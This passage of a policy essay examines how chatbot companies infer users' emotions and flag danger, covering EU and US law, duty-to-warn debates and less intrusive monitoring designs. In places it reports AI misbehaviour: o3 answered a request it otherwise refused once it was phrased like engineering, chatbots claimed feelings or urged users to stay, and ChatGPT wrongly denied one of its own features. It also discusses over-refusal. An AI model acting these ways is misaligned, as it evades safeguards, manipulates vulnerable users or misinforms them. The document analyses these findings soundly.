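Unlike a worker's employer, OpenAI does not control its users' incomes. People who dislike how a chatbot treats them can switch to another, which is far easier than finding a new job. A chatbot company also doesn't need its users to be cheerful. The worst things the workers described, such as smiling through racist abuse or losing a job over a low mood, came from a boss's demands, so they don't apply to someone using a chatbot at home.

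People probably hide their emotions from monitoring outside work too. In *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 American social media users who weren't posting to satisfy an employer. Most reacted badly to the idea of a platform inferring their emotions, and one compared emotional data to a therapist's notes. Many expected they would post less, write more vaguely or leave the platform. Four were not entirely uncomfortable, in some cases because they thought their posts were uncontroversial or because people make assumptions about one another anyway.

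People don't always do what they predict in an interview, and the researchers found some participants through their own social networks. But one woman said that predictions about her feelings didn't bother her much in general, though they would bother her a lot if they reached somebody with "direct power over me" who then treated her differently because of them. For most chatbot users, an alert to a parent or the police comes close to that situation, while a crisis-line banner does not.

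A chatbot that became more guarded with people who sound upset could also lead them to hide their feelings, which is a form of emotional labour. The late-night writer might delete "I hate my boss, I can't sleep" and ask only about the email account, so the chatbot would have no reason to ask how she was.

Chatbot users also have more to lose than workers in one respect, because they confide things that few people would tell a manager. In that way, a chatbot is more like a doctor than an employer. The survey's respondents were more comfortable with emotion software in healthcare than at work, but they could assume that healthcare providers would keep the information to themselves. Looking for people who might harm others was the most popular purpose at work, but it made no difference to respondents' comfort in healthcare. Of the healthcare purposes, they liked developing an automated therapist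 least, although they answered before ChatGPT existed and might feel differently now.

The distinction between employees and chatbot users disappears when the employer supplies the chatbot. Many people use one on a work or school account, and they may type into it as freely as they would at home. What the employer can see depends on the product and the contract, which few of them will have read. If the late-night writer used her own account, the chatbot would most likely refuse her request and ask a kind question. But a security department looking for insider threats would want to find a message like hers on a work account, and its report might go to the boss she hates.

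## What do privacy and AI laws allow?

The law lets companies infer more about people's emotions from what they type than from how they look or sound. In the European Union, an employer may not use software to detect anger in a worker's voice, but it can probably do so in her typed messages. American law sets few limits on reading emotion from text, and California and New York require some chatbot companies to watch for suicidal users. American law also largely leaves chatbot companies to decide whether to report a dangerous user to the police.

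### The European ban at work and in education

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, has banned software that infers people's emotions at work and in education since February 2025. It allows exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce it.

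The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban broadly. The workplace includes video calls, warehouses and job interviews, and the ban protects contractors and volunteers as well as employees. A call centre may not use voice software to track whether its staff are angry, but it may track whether customers are, for example to help staff cope with angry callers. It may also use emotion software to train staff, provided the results never reach the people who decide on promotions.

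The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers certified medical devices and aids for people with autism, but not monitoring general wellbeing. An employer therefore can't use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, even with good intentions. The safety exception protects life and health, not property, so it doesn't cover looking for thieves. Even where an exception applies, the employer has to limit the monitoring in time and scale, check whether something less intrusive would work, and use the data for no other purpose.

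Measuring the stress of people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals could qualify for an exception. Detecting their fatigue doesn't need one, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. The factory team leader in Roemmich and colleagues' study made much the same distinction between tiredness and anger.

In one of the Commission's examples, software that infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent counts as emotion recognition. A school could try to justify the software on safety grounds, but it would struggle to show that monitoring every student all year was strictly necessary, especially since anger is weak evidence of an attack.

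The ban does not cover customers. A bank may use cameras to pick out people who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it has safeguards and does not track its staff. The TSA tried something very similar at American airports. Legislators singled out work and education for a good reason, which is that employers and schools have so much power over the people they monitor, but a customer whom software mistakes for a robber also has little power.

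### Why typed words fall outside the ban

The text of the ban refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention faces, voices or biometric data. But elsewhere the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Commission applies that definition to the ban too, so that all the Act's rules on emotion cover the same kind of system.

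Biometric data come from measuring a person's body or behaviour. If the late-night writer types "I hate my boss" on a work computer, the speed and rhythm of her typing are biometric data, but the words are not. The Commission therefore interprets the ban as covering emotions inferred from keystrokes but not from written text. The AI Act's definition is wider than the one in EU privacy law because it includes data that cannot identify anyone. An employer therefore could not avoid the ban by showing that thousands of people type with the same rhythm.

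Software that detects anger from the pitch or volume of a voice recording uses biometric data, but software that transcribes the recording and analyses only the words probably does not, according to the Commission's reasoning.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them. A worker's lawyer could argue that the legislators used the narrower, defined term in other articles and deliberately avoided it in this one. The reason for the ban, an employer's power over its staff, applies equally to emotions inferred from emails and from faces. But the Act's preamble refers to biometric data when it explains the dangers of emotion recognition, and a ban that covered all text could outlaw a harmless tool that warns people when an email sounds rude. The Commission's reading seems more likely to survive, but its distinction between biometric data and text has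 little to do with harm. Labat and colleagues' customer-service experiment showed how badly outsiders can misread feelings from text alone.

Another of the Act's bans is not limited to biometric data. It prohibits AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but allows systems that support a human assessment of objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban is aimed mainly at police work and applies to private companies only in some circumstances, so it may not cover a chatbot company's own safety screening. It would still be sensible for such a company to rely on facts that someone can check, such as a named target or a newly bought gun, and not to treat a gloomy temperament as evidence of a crime. Threat assessors already work in much this way.

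### Disclosure now, stricter rules later

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition in the EU have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the duty applies whether the software works live or analyses recordings afterwards. A written notice, an icon or a spoken announcement can be enough. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes.

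Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, gives as examples a wearable device that infers mood and a game that captures players' expressions. Both use biometric data, as the Act's definition requires. A company whose chatbot looks for despair only in typed words therefore has no duty under this rule to tell users, although most chatbot monitoring works this way. EU privacy law does require companies to explain how they use personal data, but users are much more likely to miss a line in a long privacy policy than a notice on the screen.

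Emotion recognition outside work and education counts as "high-risk" under the Act. Developers will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm COBALT notes that systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes substantially, and that the regulation doesn't define "substantially". A company could release a mood-reading voice assistant in November 2027 and avoid the duties until it substantially changes the design.

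The same amending law could help reduce bias. Developers of any AI system, not just high-risk ones, may now use sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A company would therefore have a clearer legal way to test whether its classifier attributes more anger to one ethnic group's writing.

### Is a mood health data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to typed words as well as voices. The AI Act leaves it intact, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so monitoring that the AI Act permits can still be illegal. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there.

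The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. The labels "suicidal" and "possible psychosis" clearly do, but "angry" usually wouldn't, since healthy people often get angry. "Distressed" is harder to classify, and the answer probably depends on whether the company is using it to describe a passing mood or a possible illness.

The Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly. In 2022, it held that data can be sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive information from them. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. In 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the customer might be buying them for somebody else. A classifier's guess that a user is suicidal would therefore probably be health data even when wrong.

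A company needs a legal basis to use any personal data. To examine a request for someone else's password, it could rely on its *legitimate interests*, which means weighing its interest in preventing crime against the user's interests and rights. To use health data it also needs one of a short list of exceptions, and they suit a chatbot company badly:

- *Explicit consent* works for a feature that users choose to turn on, such as Trusted Contact. It is useless for finding attackers, who can refuse.
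- *Vital interests* allows a company to use health data to save a life, but only if the person concerned is physically or legally unable to consent. A hospital can rely on it for an unconscious patient. Most people who are typing to a chatbot can still consent.
- *Substantial public interest* requires an EU or national law that authorises the use.
- *Health care* generally requires a professional with a duty of secrecy.

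A company therefore has a workable legal basis for helping users if they agree in advance. A company that wanted to use inferred mental illness to find attackers would probably need a new law. It could avoid much of the problem by judging threats from what people say they plan to do, without labelling their mental health.

These restrictions can also keep people from getting help. In 2017, Facebook introduced software to detect posts by suicidal users, but it left out the EU because of privacy law. Some Europeans who would have welcomed a message from a crisis service presumably did not get one.

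### Decisions without a human

The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A police referral certainly has such an effect, while a helpline banner hardly does. But OpenAI's human reviewers assess cases before the company refers anyone to the police, so that decision is not fully automated.

The review has to be real, though. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. If a reviewer approved almost every flag at a glance, a court could treat the flag itself as the decision. A system that automatically paused accounts after several chats about violence would face even more legal risk, at least if losing the account seriously affected the user.

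Companies may make such decisions automatically if the decisions are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the contract exception is not enough.

The Future of Privacy Forum asks which law prevails if an automated decision meets one of these exceptions but involves a practice that the AI Act bans. The cautious answer is to comply with both, since a GDPR exception does not permit breaking another law.

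The reform that took effect in July 2026 doesn't change these rules, because it amends the AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes it as part of a larger package that the Commission published in November 2025. The GDPR amendments are in a separate proposal. As the Commission published it, that proposal would make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract and would give AI developers more room to handle sensitive data left in their training sets. It leaves out a change from a leaked draft that would have limited the extra protection to data that directly reveal a person's health, which would have removed the protection from many inferred conditions.

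### American privacy law

The United States has no general federal law on inferring emotions. Some states regulate particular kinds of data, with large gaps between their laws. Illinois's biometric law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint or face scan, and people can sue over violations. The law doesn't cover typed words.

Washington's My Health My Data Act is closer to the GDPR. It covers mental-health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect this information unless it needs the information to provide a service the user requested. But the law's restrictions don't prevent companies from detecting or investigating illegal activity. A company may therefore have a stronger legal basis for using a person's inferred mental state to investigate a crime than to offer unrequested help.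 This is backwards if the main concern is harm from mistakes, because a mistaken investigation can hurt someone more than an unneeded offer of help.

In 2025, Illinois barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states, but a general chatbot that does not offer therapy can still detect these in its users.

Federal law deals more directly with police referrals. The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving the contents of customers' messages to the government without legal process. It makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the exception permits disclosure but does not require it, and that no other American law imposes a general duty on companies to report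 serious threats.

The exception's wording fits an announced shooting better than a vague danger months away. OpenAI's newer referral criteria no longer require a target, a means or a time, so some referrals could be harder to describe as emergencies. The company would have a good defence if its staff sincerely believed the danger was urgent, but the exception was not written for people who merely seem troubled.

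### The laws that require detection

New York was the first of the two states to put a crisis-detection duty into effect. Since 5 November 2025, its law has prohibited offering an "AI companion" without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

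New York's definition of emotion recognition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, includes sentiment analysis of text, which the European Commission excludes. But New York uses the term only to help define AI companions, and does not restrict the practice. To count as a companion, a system must remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The maker of a general assistant could argue that the assistant doesn't do all three.

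The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is broader, covering chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. In its bill analysis *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. The law requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

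On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which adds protections for users under 18. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line, or do both. If the operator notifies the parent, it must tell the child. It may not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

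That exception could protect a pupil like the one in Durham, whose family was unsupportive, but only if the operator knew about the family. A later section, which doesn't repeat the exception, requires the operator to notify a parent where practicable if it learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. The operator must also keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. Those records could help a bereaved family find out what happened, but they also preserve what a teenager said when most distressed.

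SB 1119 requires chatbots' long-term memory to be off by default for children, but information needed to keep the child safe does not count as memory, so a company could probably still use safety summaries. The crisis protocol covers suicide and self-harm and does not require companies to report threats against other people.

AB 1988 proposed a broader duty. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in April 2026 would require operators to monitor for statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After one such statement, the chatbot would warn the user and refer them to a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop answering until a person had reviewed the conversation. Operators could not describe the pause as a punishment. The committee's summary gives no deadline for the review,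 so a suicidal person could be left waiting for a reviewer while the chatbot displayed only the crisis information.

### Could a company have a duty to warn?

American courts don't usually hold people responsible for failing to stop someone else's crime. They can make an exception for someone who has a *special relationship* with the dangerous person or the victim. In *Tarasoff*, the Berkeley case that led to the duty-to-warn laws, the Supreme Court of California held that treating a patient creates such a relationship.

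Therapists have a duty to protect a potential victim when they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

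Lawyers could use *Tarasoff* against an AI company when its staff have read a threat and know who the target is. The company may be the only one that knows about the threat, and calling the police would take it little effort. It may also have encouraged the user to confide by offering what feels like therapy. Its public promises to refer dangerous users could support another argument, because American law sometimes holds people liable when they take on a protective task and do it carelessly. A victim would usually have to show that the carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on the promise.

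An AI company is otherwise very different from a therapist. It has not examined the user, and there is no established professional standard for diagnosing danger from chats. A therapist may see a few dozen patients, while ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If courts required the company to find every danger it should have noticed, it would have a strong reason to scan everything and report anyone who might be dangerous. If they required it to act only on dangers its staff had actually noticed, it could reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers.

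A narrow duty would be easier to defend, such as one that applies only when a human reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious danger to an identifiable person. The Florida man who described killing his ex-girlfriend would have met that test. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may show whether courts will recognise any duty. Edwards found that duty-to-warn laws may have raised homicides, so a broad duty might not save lives.

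### Proposals for mandatory reporting

Legislators could settle the matter without waiting for the courts. Van Dort proposes that companies send content their algorithms flag as a serious threat to a national tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. Her model is the American system for child exploitation material, which requires companies to report such material once they know about it but not to search for it. The largest companies face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report it.

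Independent experts would have less reason than a company to worry about lawsuits, and they could develop consistent standards. But the comparison with child exploitation has a serious weakness, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, while a worrying message is usually only weak evidence of a future one. In the worked example of 900 million users, the first screen wrongly flagged about 900,000 people a week. A tipline that received every algorithmic flag would hold a file on all of them, and its experts would see little that the company's reviewers had not seen. Requiring human review before each report would help, though companies that faced fines only for reporting too little would still report too much.

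In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The article covers hosting services of any size, although Van Dort presents it as a rule for large platforms. It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so the duty does not require companies to search for such information.

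Canada's government responded to Tumbler Ridge by pressuring AI companies and then introducing a bill. Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2026) opposed using an earlier online-harms bill to regulate chatbots. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* argued for bringing them under such a law immediately.

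The resulting proposal, Bill C-34, does not make companies report users, but the text published by the Parliament of Canada would require them to disclose the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify the police. They would also have to publish how many notifications they made and to which agencies, unless this could prejudice an investigation. OpenAI does not currently publish these details in full. The law firm network GALA says that a new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and that companies could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

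The bill would impose a stricter duty on the chatbot itself. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to seriously injure or kill someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human was available at that moment. Requiring an available human is an improvement, because a call to a crisis line may otherwise go unanswered. It is less clear that the chatbot should interrupt immediately. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT, would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first.

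An opinion piece in the Epoch Times, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, objects that a company can't find these statements without monitoring every conversation. This is true in a sense, but a chatbot already has to process each message to answer it. It could recognise a suicidal statement and respond without creating a flag or showing the chat to staff. The objection is much stronger if companies keep records of what they detect. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

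### When the duties collide

Laws in New York and California call for chatbots to recognise suicidal users, while the GDPR and Washington's health-data law restrict collecting that information. A company can reduce the conflict by responding to what people say without recording how they seem to feel. The New York and Canadian provisions refer to what a user "expresses", and neither requires a score for anger or sadness.

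The conflict remains because recognising a suicidal message is itself a use of health data in the EU, and an American crisis law can't provide the European legal basis for it. A company that runs one service worldwide may therefore need different settings or consent screens in different places. Record-keeping rules could also conflict, since California requires companies to keep some of a child's conversations for three years, while the GDPR requires them to delete personal data once they no longer need it.

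A text chatbot that an employer provides to its staff shows where these laws leave gaps.

| What the employer's system does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for anger in typed messages | Outside the AI Act's ban, on the Commission's reading, but the GDPR applies | No general ban |
| Looks for anger in tone of voice or typing rhythm | Banned, with narrow medical and safety exceptions | Few limits, though Illinois requires consent for voiceprints |
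| Labels an employee as depressed | The label is probably health data | Disability law may restrict it as a medical examination |
| Shows a suicidal employee a crisis line | Allowed, but the AI Act doesn't require it | Allowed, but the New York and California laws exempt workplace tools |

Suppose the late-night writer works in Dublin and types her message about her boss's email into the company chatbot. Her employer has a legitimate interest in protecting its accounts, so it could justify examining her request. Storing a record of her anger and sleeplessness would be much harder to justify, because the GDPR limits companies to the data they need. Her consent would probably not help, since European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers.

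If the chatbot also analysed her typing rhythm for signs of an insider threat, the AI Act's ban would apply. The safety exception would not cover this, because her boss's email does not concern anyone's life or health. From December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will also cover software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, including through text. The employer may then have to meet stricter standards even if it analyses only her words.

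Employers in New York must give employees written notice that they monitor electronic communications, but the notice doesn't have to mention emotions. Federal disability law limits medical examinations of employees, so using software designed to detect depression could be illegal without a good job-related reason. An employee would find it much harder to challenge a record that she merely sounded angry.

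Suppose she had written that she wanted to die. Neither New York's nor California's chatbot law would require the system to give her a helpline number, though her employer could keep a record of her mood. New York's companion law exempts systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and California's SB 1119 exempts chatbots that an employer provides exclusively to its staff for use at work. These exemptions make sense for a tool that only summarises spreadsheets, but many workplace chatbots will discuss anything.

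## What would less intrusive monitoring look like?

The law gives chatbot companies a lot of freedom in how they look for danger, so how much monitoring harms users depends mostly on its design. Companies can make monitoring less intrusive by learning less about people, or by doing less to them when the monitoring might be wrong. They already use some of these designs and could combine most of them.

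### Judging the request and the plan

The simplest alternative to reading people's moods is to judge what they ask for and any plan they state. OpenAI already trains its models in a related way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that scores the safety of the model's answer instead of classifying requests as innocent or malicious.

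Sorting requests by apparent intent had worked badly, because people could avoid a refusal by writing like an engineer. The researchers asked o3, an older OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound in two slightly different ways. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

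Under the new method, each answer earns the model a reward during training:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1, and the two scores are multiplied. A very helpful but seriously dangerous answer therefore scores 0. A bare refusal is safe but scores low because it doesn't help anyone. The model scores best when it helps as far as it safely can, for example with general information or a legitimate alternative.

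The researchers' examples of requests with unclear intent include asking how to regain access to an account, since the answer could help someone break into another person's account. The late-night writer who wants to get into her boss's email would therefore get no instructions for doing so, but she might learn how to ask the IT department for access or how to document unpaid wages. Her anger doesn't affect the safety score, but it can affect the helpfulness score, which includes support for the user's wellbeing. A reply that also asked about her sleep might score higher on helpfulness.

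In tests at OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. In one comparison, between two models that differed only in their safety training, reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. When software graded the answers, the new model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with crime. The researchers did not test whether an angry or desperate tone changes the answers, which would be a useful and inexpensive experiment.

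Scoring answers limits what an attacker can learn, but it doesn't alert anyone to him. For that, a company needs a second rule that flags stated plans. Such a rule would have flagged the Florida man who named his ex-girlfriend, a deadline and a weapon, whatever his tone. It would miss a man who asks only ordinary questions, and software that takes idioms literally would flag everyone who says they "could kill" their boss.

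The U.S. Secret Service advises people not to wait for a specific threat, which is a good argument against monitoring rules that require a target, a weapon and a date. The advice gives less support for scoring people's moods, because a rule about content can also cover warning signs such as admiration for earlier killers or repeated questions about one person's movements.

### Watching the chatbot instead of the user

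A company can also monitor what its chatbot says. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, argues that software cannot detect psychological harm directly, because the harm depends on the person and may build up over many conversations. The study instead looks for chatbot behavior that could plausibly contribute to harm.

They chose eight chatbot behaviors. Four are claims to be conscious, to have a human past, to have a body, and to feel emotions. In the other four, the chatbot encourages the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade somebody's privacy.

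To train a detector, the team used software to write prompts and scenarios that might provoke each behaviour, and collected 47,062 replies from several companies' models. A language model judged the replies three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 of them and agreed with 92.4%.

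The detector first uses a low-compute classifier to pick out suspicious replies, then sends those to a language model. It flags a reply only if both detect one of the behaviours. On a separate set of replies labelled by the human annotator, its precision was 86% and its sensitivity 76%, averaged over the eight behaviours. Its F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the language model alone, and it made 73% fewer calls to that model. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations in which these behaviours are rare, it made 97.1% fewer calls, few enough for it to run on a very large service.

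Some of the results are weaker. The F1 score for claims of emotion was below 0.58 for every detector the team tried. Role-play also caused problems, possibly because the language model took stage directions about touching someone as claims to have a body. On WildChat, the two-stage detector reportedly flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone only 0.4%, which looks like a mistake because the detector can't flag anything without the language model's agreement.

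In conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion, after a reply with one of these behaviours, the next reply was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same behaviour. A company could therefore ignore single lapses and look for repeated ones. Whether repeated lapses predict harm is unknown, and Akpinar and colleagues say that finding out would require following users over time.

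This design addresses the danger that the chatbot itself makes someone worse, which is what British Columbia alleges about ChatGPT. It cannot find attackers, because if a man describes a murder plan and the chatbot responds impeccably, the detector has nothing to flag. It would also have missed the worst reply in Sophie Rottenberg's conversations, because writing a suicide note isn't one of the eight behaviours, though a company could add it.

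If the chatbot helped the late-night writer get into her boss's account, the detector should flag the reply as a privacy violation. The company would then have a reason to fix its model, but not to investigate her. The researchers warn companies not to use the results to judge particular users or conversations. This warning is necessary because replies reveal a great deal about the messages they answer. For example, a record that ChatGPT said "I'm so sorry you want to die" is nearly as private as the user's own words.

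### Responding inside the conversation

A chatbot can often respond to an ambiguous or worrying message without flagging the chat or showing it to anyone. In the late-night writer's case, it could ask, "Has he given you access to that account before?"

Tang and colleagues interviewed chatbot users and mental-health professionals, and both groups wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing. "Ask what somebody means," one user said. A professional imagined a person looking for methamphetamine because their landlord would accept it as rent. A clinician who asked what the person needed would discover the housing problem, which a chatbot that judged only the request would miss.

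*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), whose test included 575 ambiguous questions, found that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Developers can instruct them to ask. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested instructions such as asking "one targeted question" when the user's intent is unclear and the answer would change what is safe to say. But it found that system prompts affect how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

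The model also has to use the user's answer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) introduces a test of whether models become helpful again once a user explains a harmless purpose, and cites earlier findings that models often fail to use the context they have. A chatbot that asks a question and then refuses anyway may be more annoying than one that refuses immediately.

An attacker can lie, but this matters less if the chatbot uses the answer to decide what kind of help to offer and withholds dangerous instructions either way. If the late-night writer says her boss gave her access, the chatbot can tell her to ask him or IT for a reset, which is no help to someone who is lying.

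The usual response to a suicidal user within the conversation is to suggest a crisis line. Chatbots now do this almost every time, but many stop as soon as the user declines. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. In each, a simulated user made a suicidal statement, then turned down up to ten suggestions of outside help and changed the subject to medieval history.

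The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five product lines with both an older and a newer version, the newer one stopped sooner.

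A chatbot can be persistent without taking good care of the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked about the user's safety after the change of subject. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, but rarely mentioned outside help again. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could deepen the isolation that makes a crisis dangerous.

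Only 2% of the replies that urged people to get help asked what was stopping them. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Rottenberg's conversations, would have asked that. Asking this is probably the easiest improvement, since it needs no new data and no reviewer. Nepal and colleagues caution that nobody has established how a chatbot should respond to a refusal, and they tested models without the extra safeguards that consumer apps may add.

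The main objection to keeping everything inside the conversation is that some people will refuse every suggestion and die without anyone knowing they were at risk. Rottenberg's parents would have had no more warning under this design than they actually had.

### Keeping help separate from suspicion

OpenAI's safety summaries can currently record both suicidal and violent conversations. A stricter design would separate welfare from enforcement, with different classifiers, data and staff for each. The welfare classifier would detect people in crisis, and its results would go only to the chatbot and a welfare team. The enforcement classifier would detect threats and plans, and would never receive a label such as "probable acute distress", so asking for help could not raise a person's suspicion score.

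Even with separate databases, signs of distress could affect enforcement, because both classifiers read the same messages. If the people who labelled the enforcement training data tended to mark distressed writers as dangerous, the enforcement classifier could learn to do the same without seeing a welfare label. A company could test for this by adding or removing signs of distress in several thousand conversations, keeping the requests and plans the same, and checking whether the enforcement scores change, which would show that the separation had failed.

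No company has reported trying full separation, so there is no direct evidence that it works. The case for it rests on people's fear of what seeking help will lead to. For example, a woman in Tang and colleagues' study avoids the 988 crisis line because it might send the police. Even features that companies present as help can leave some doubt about what will follow. According to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, the privacy terms for Trusted Contact allow the company to share information about the arrangement with the authorities where the law requires it or where that is necessary for safety.

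Separating welfare monitoring from enforcement wouldn't hide threats against other people, even when the person making them is also a danger to themselves, as some of the shooters in the FBI's study were. The enforcement classifier would still scan every message and detect such threats. A welfare reviewer who came across one could pass on that statement without the rest of the conversation. The company would only lose the ability to infer danger to others from despair alone, which is very weak evidence that someone is planning violence.

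Separation also costs money and takes discipline. It would split a small review team that already struggles to keep up into two smaller ones, and after the next attack people would ask why the two teams hadn't talked to each other.

### Letting people choose who hears

OpenAI's Trusted Contact is the most developed example of monitoring that adults choose for themselves. OpenAI launched it on 7 May 2026 after advice from clinicians and the American Psychological Association. The user picks one adult and must give that person's email address, but a phone number is optional. The contact has a week to accept and doesn't need a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* suggests talking to the contact first and offers sample wording.

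ChatGPT warns the user before staff review a conversation and decide whether to alert the user's trusted contact, and this warning is a real safeguard. In *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises not to send a conversation for this review unless the user has seen the warning. The sample alert includes advice for the contact on what to say and a note that OpenAI's systems "may not always interpret every conversation perfectly".

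Either person can end the arrangement. The contact gets a message if the user removes them, which could make it awkward to remove a former partner. The feature doesn't work on business or university accounts, so the late-night writer could not use it on her work account.

ChatGPT's feature for people in crisis only helps those who know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes how its reporter, who used ChatGPT, had never seen the feature mentioned. Neither had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague, Megan Lim, signed up as a new user and saw no mention of it during the process. When asked directly, ChatGPT said it couldn't see such a feature and suggested it was in another app. It changed its answer only when the reporter insisted.

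Lim appears to have been speaking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work with voice. The denial may have been partly right, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to guess why. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature when somebody is typing about suicidal thoughts, and described adoption as good without giving a number. A handful of journalists can't show how many people are missing the feature, though OpenAI could publish the figure.

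The timing is also a problem. Holly Wilcox, of Johns Hopkins, thinks it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency, much as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact. Whiteside found the steps simple but thought she might struggle with them if she were very upset. In her organisation's focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

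Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that the feature will reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and a chatbot's suggestion may not overcome that belief. She still sees the feature as another chance for people to get human support.

Letting users choose who is alerted makes this design much easier to defend than sending alerts without their knowledge, but it helps people with the fewest trusted friends the least. It also does nothing to prevent violence against others, since someone planning an attack won't nominate a person who would stop them.

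### Keeping less data

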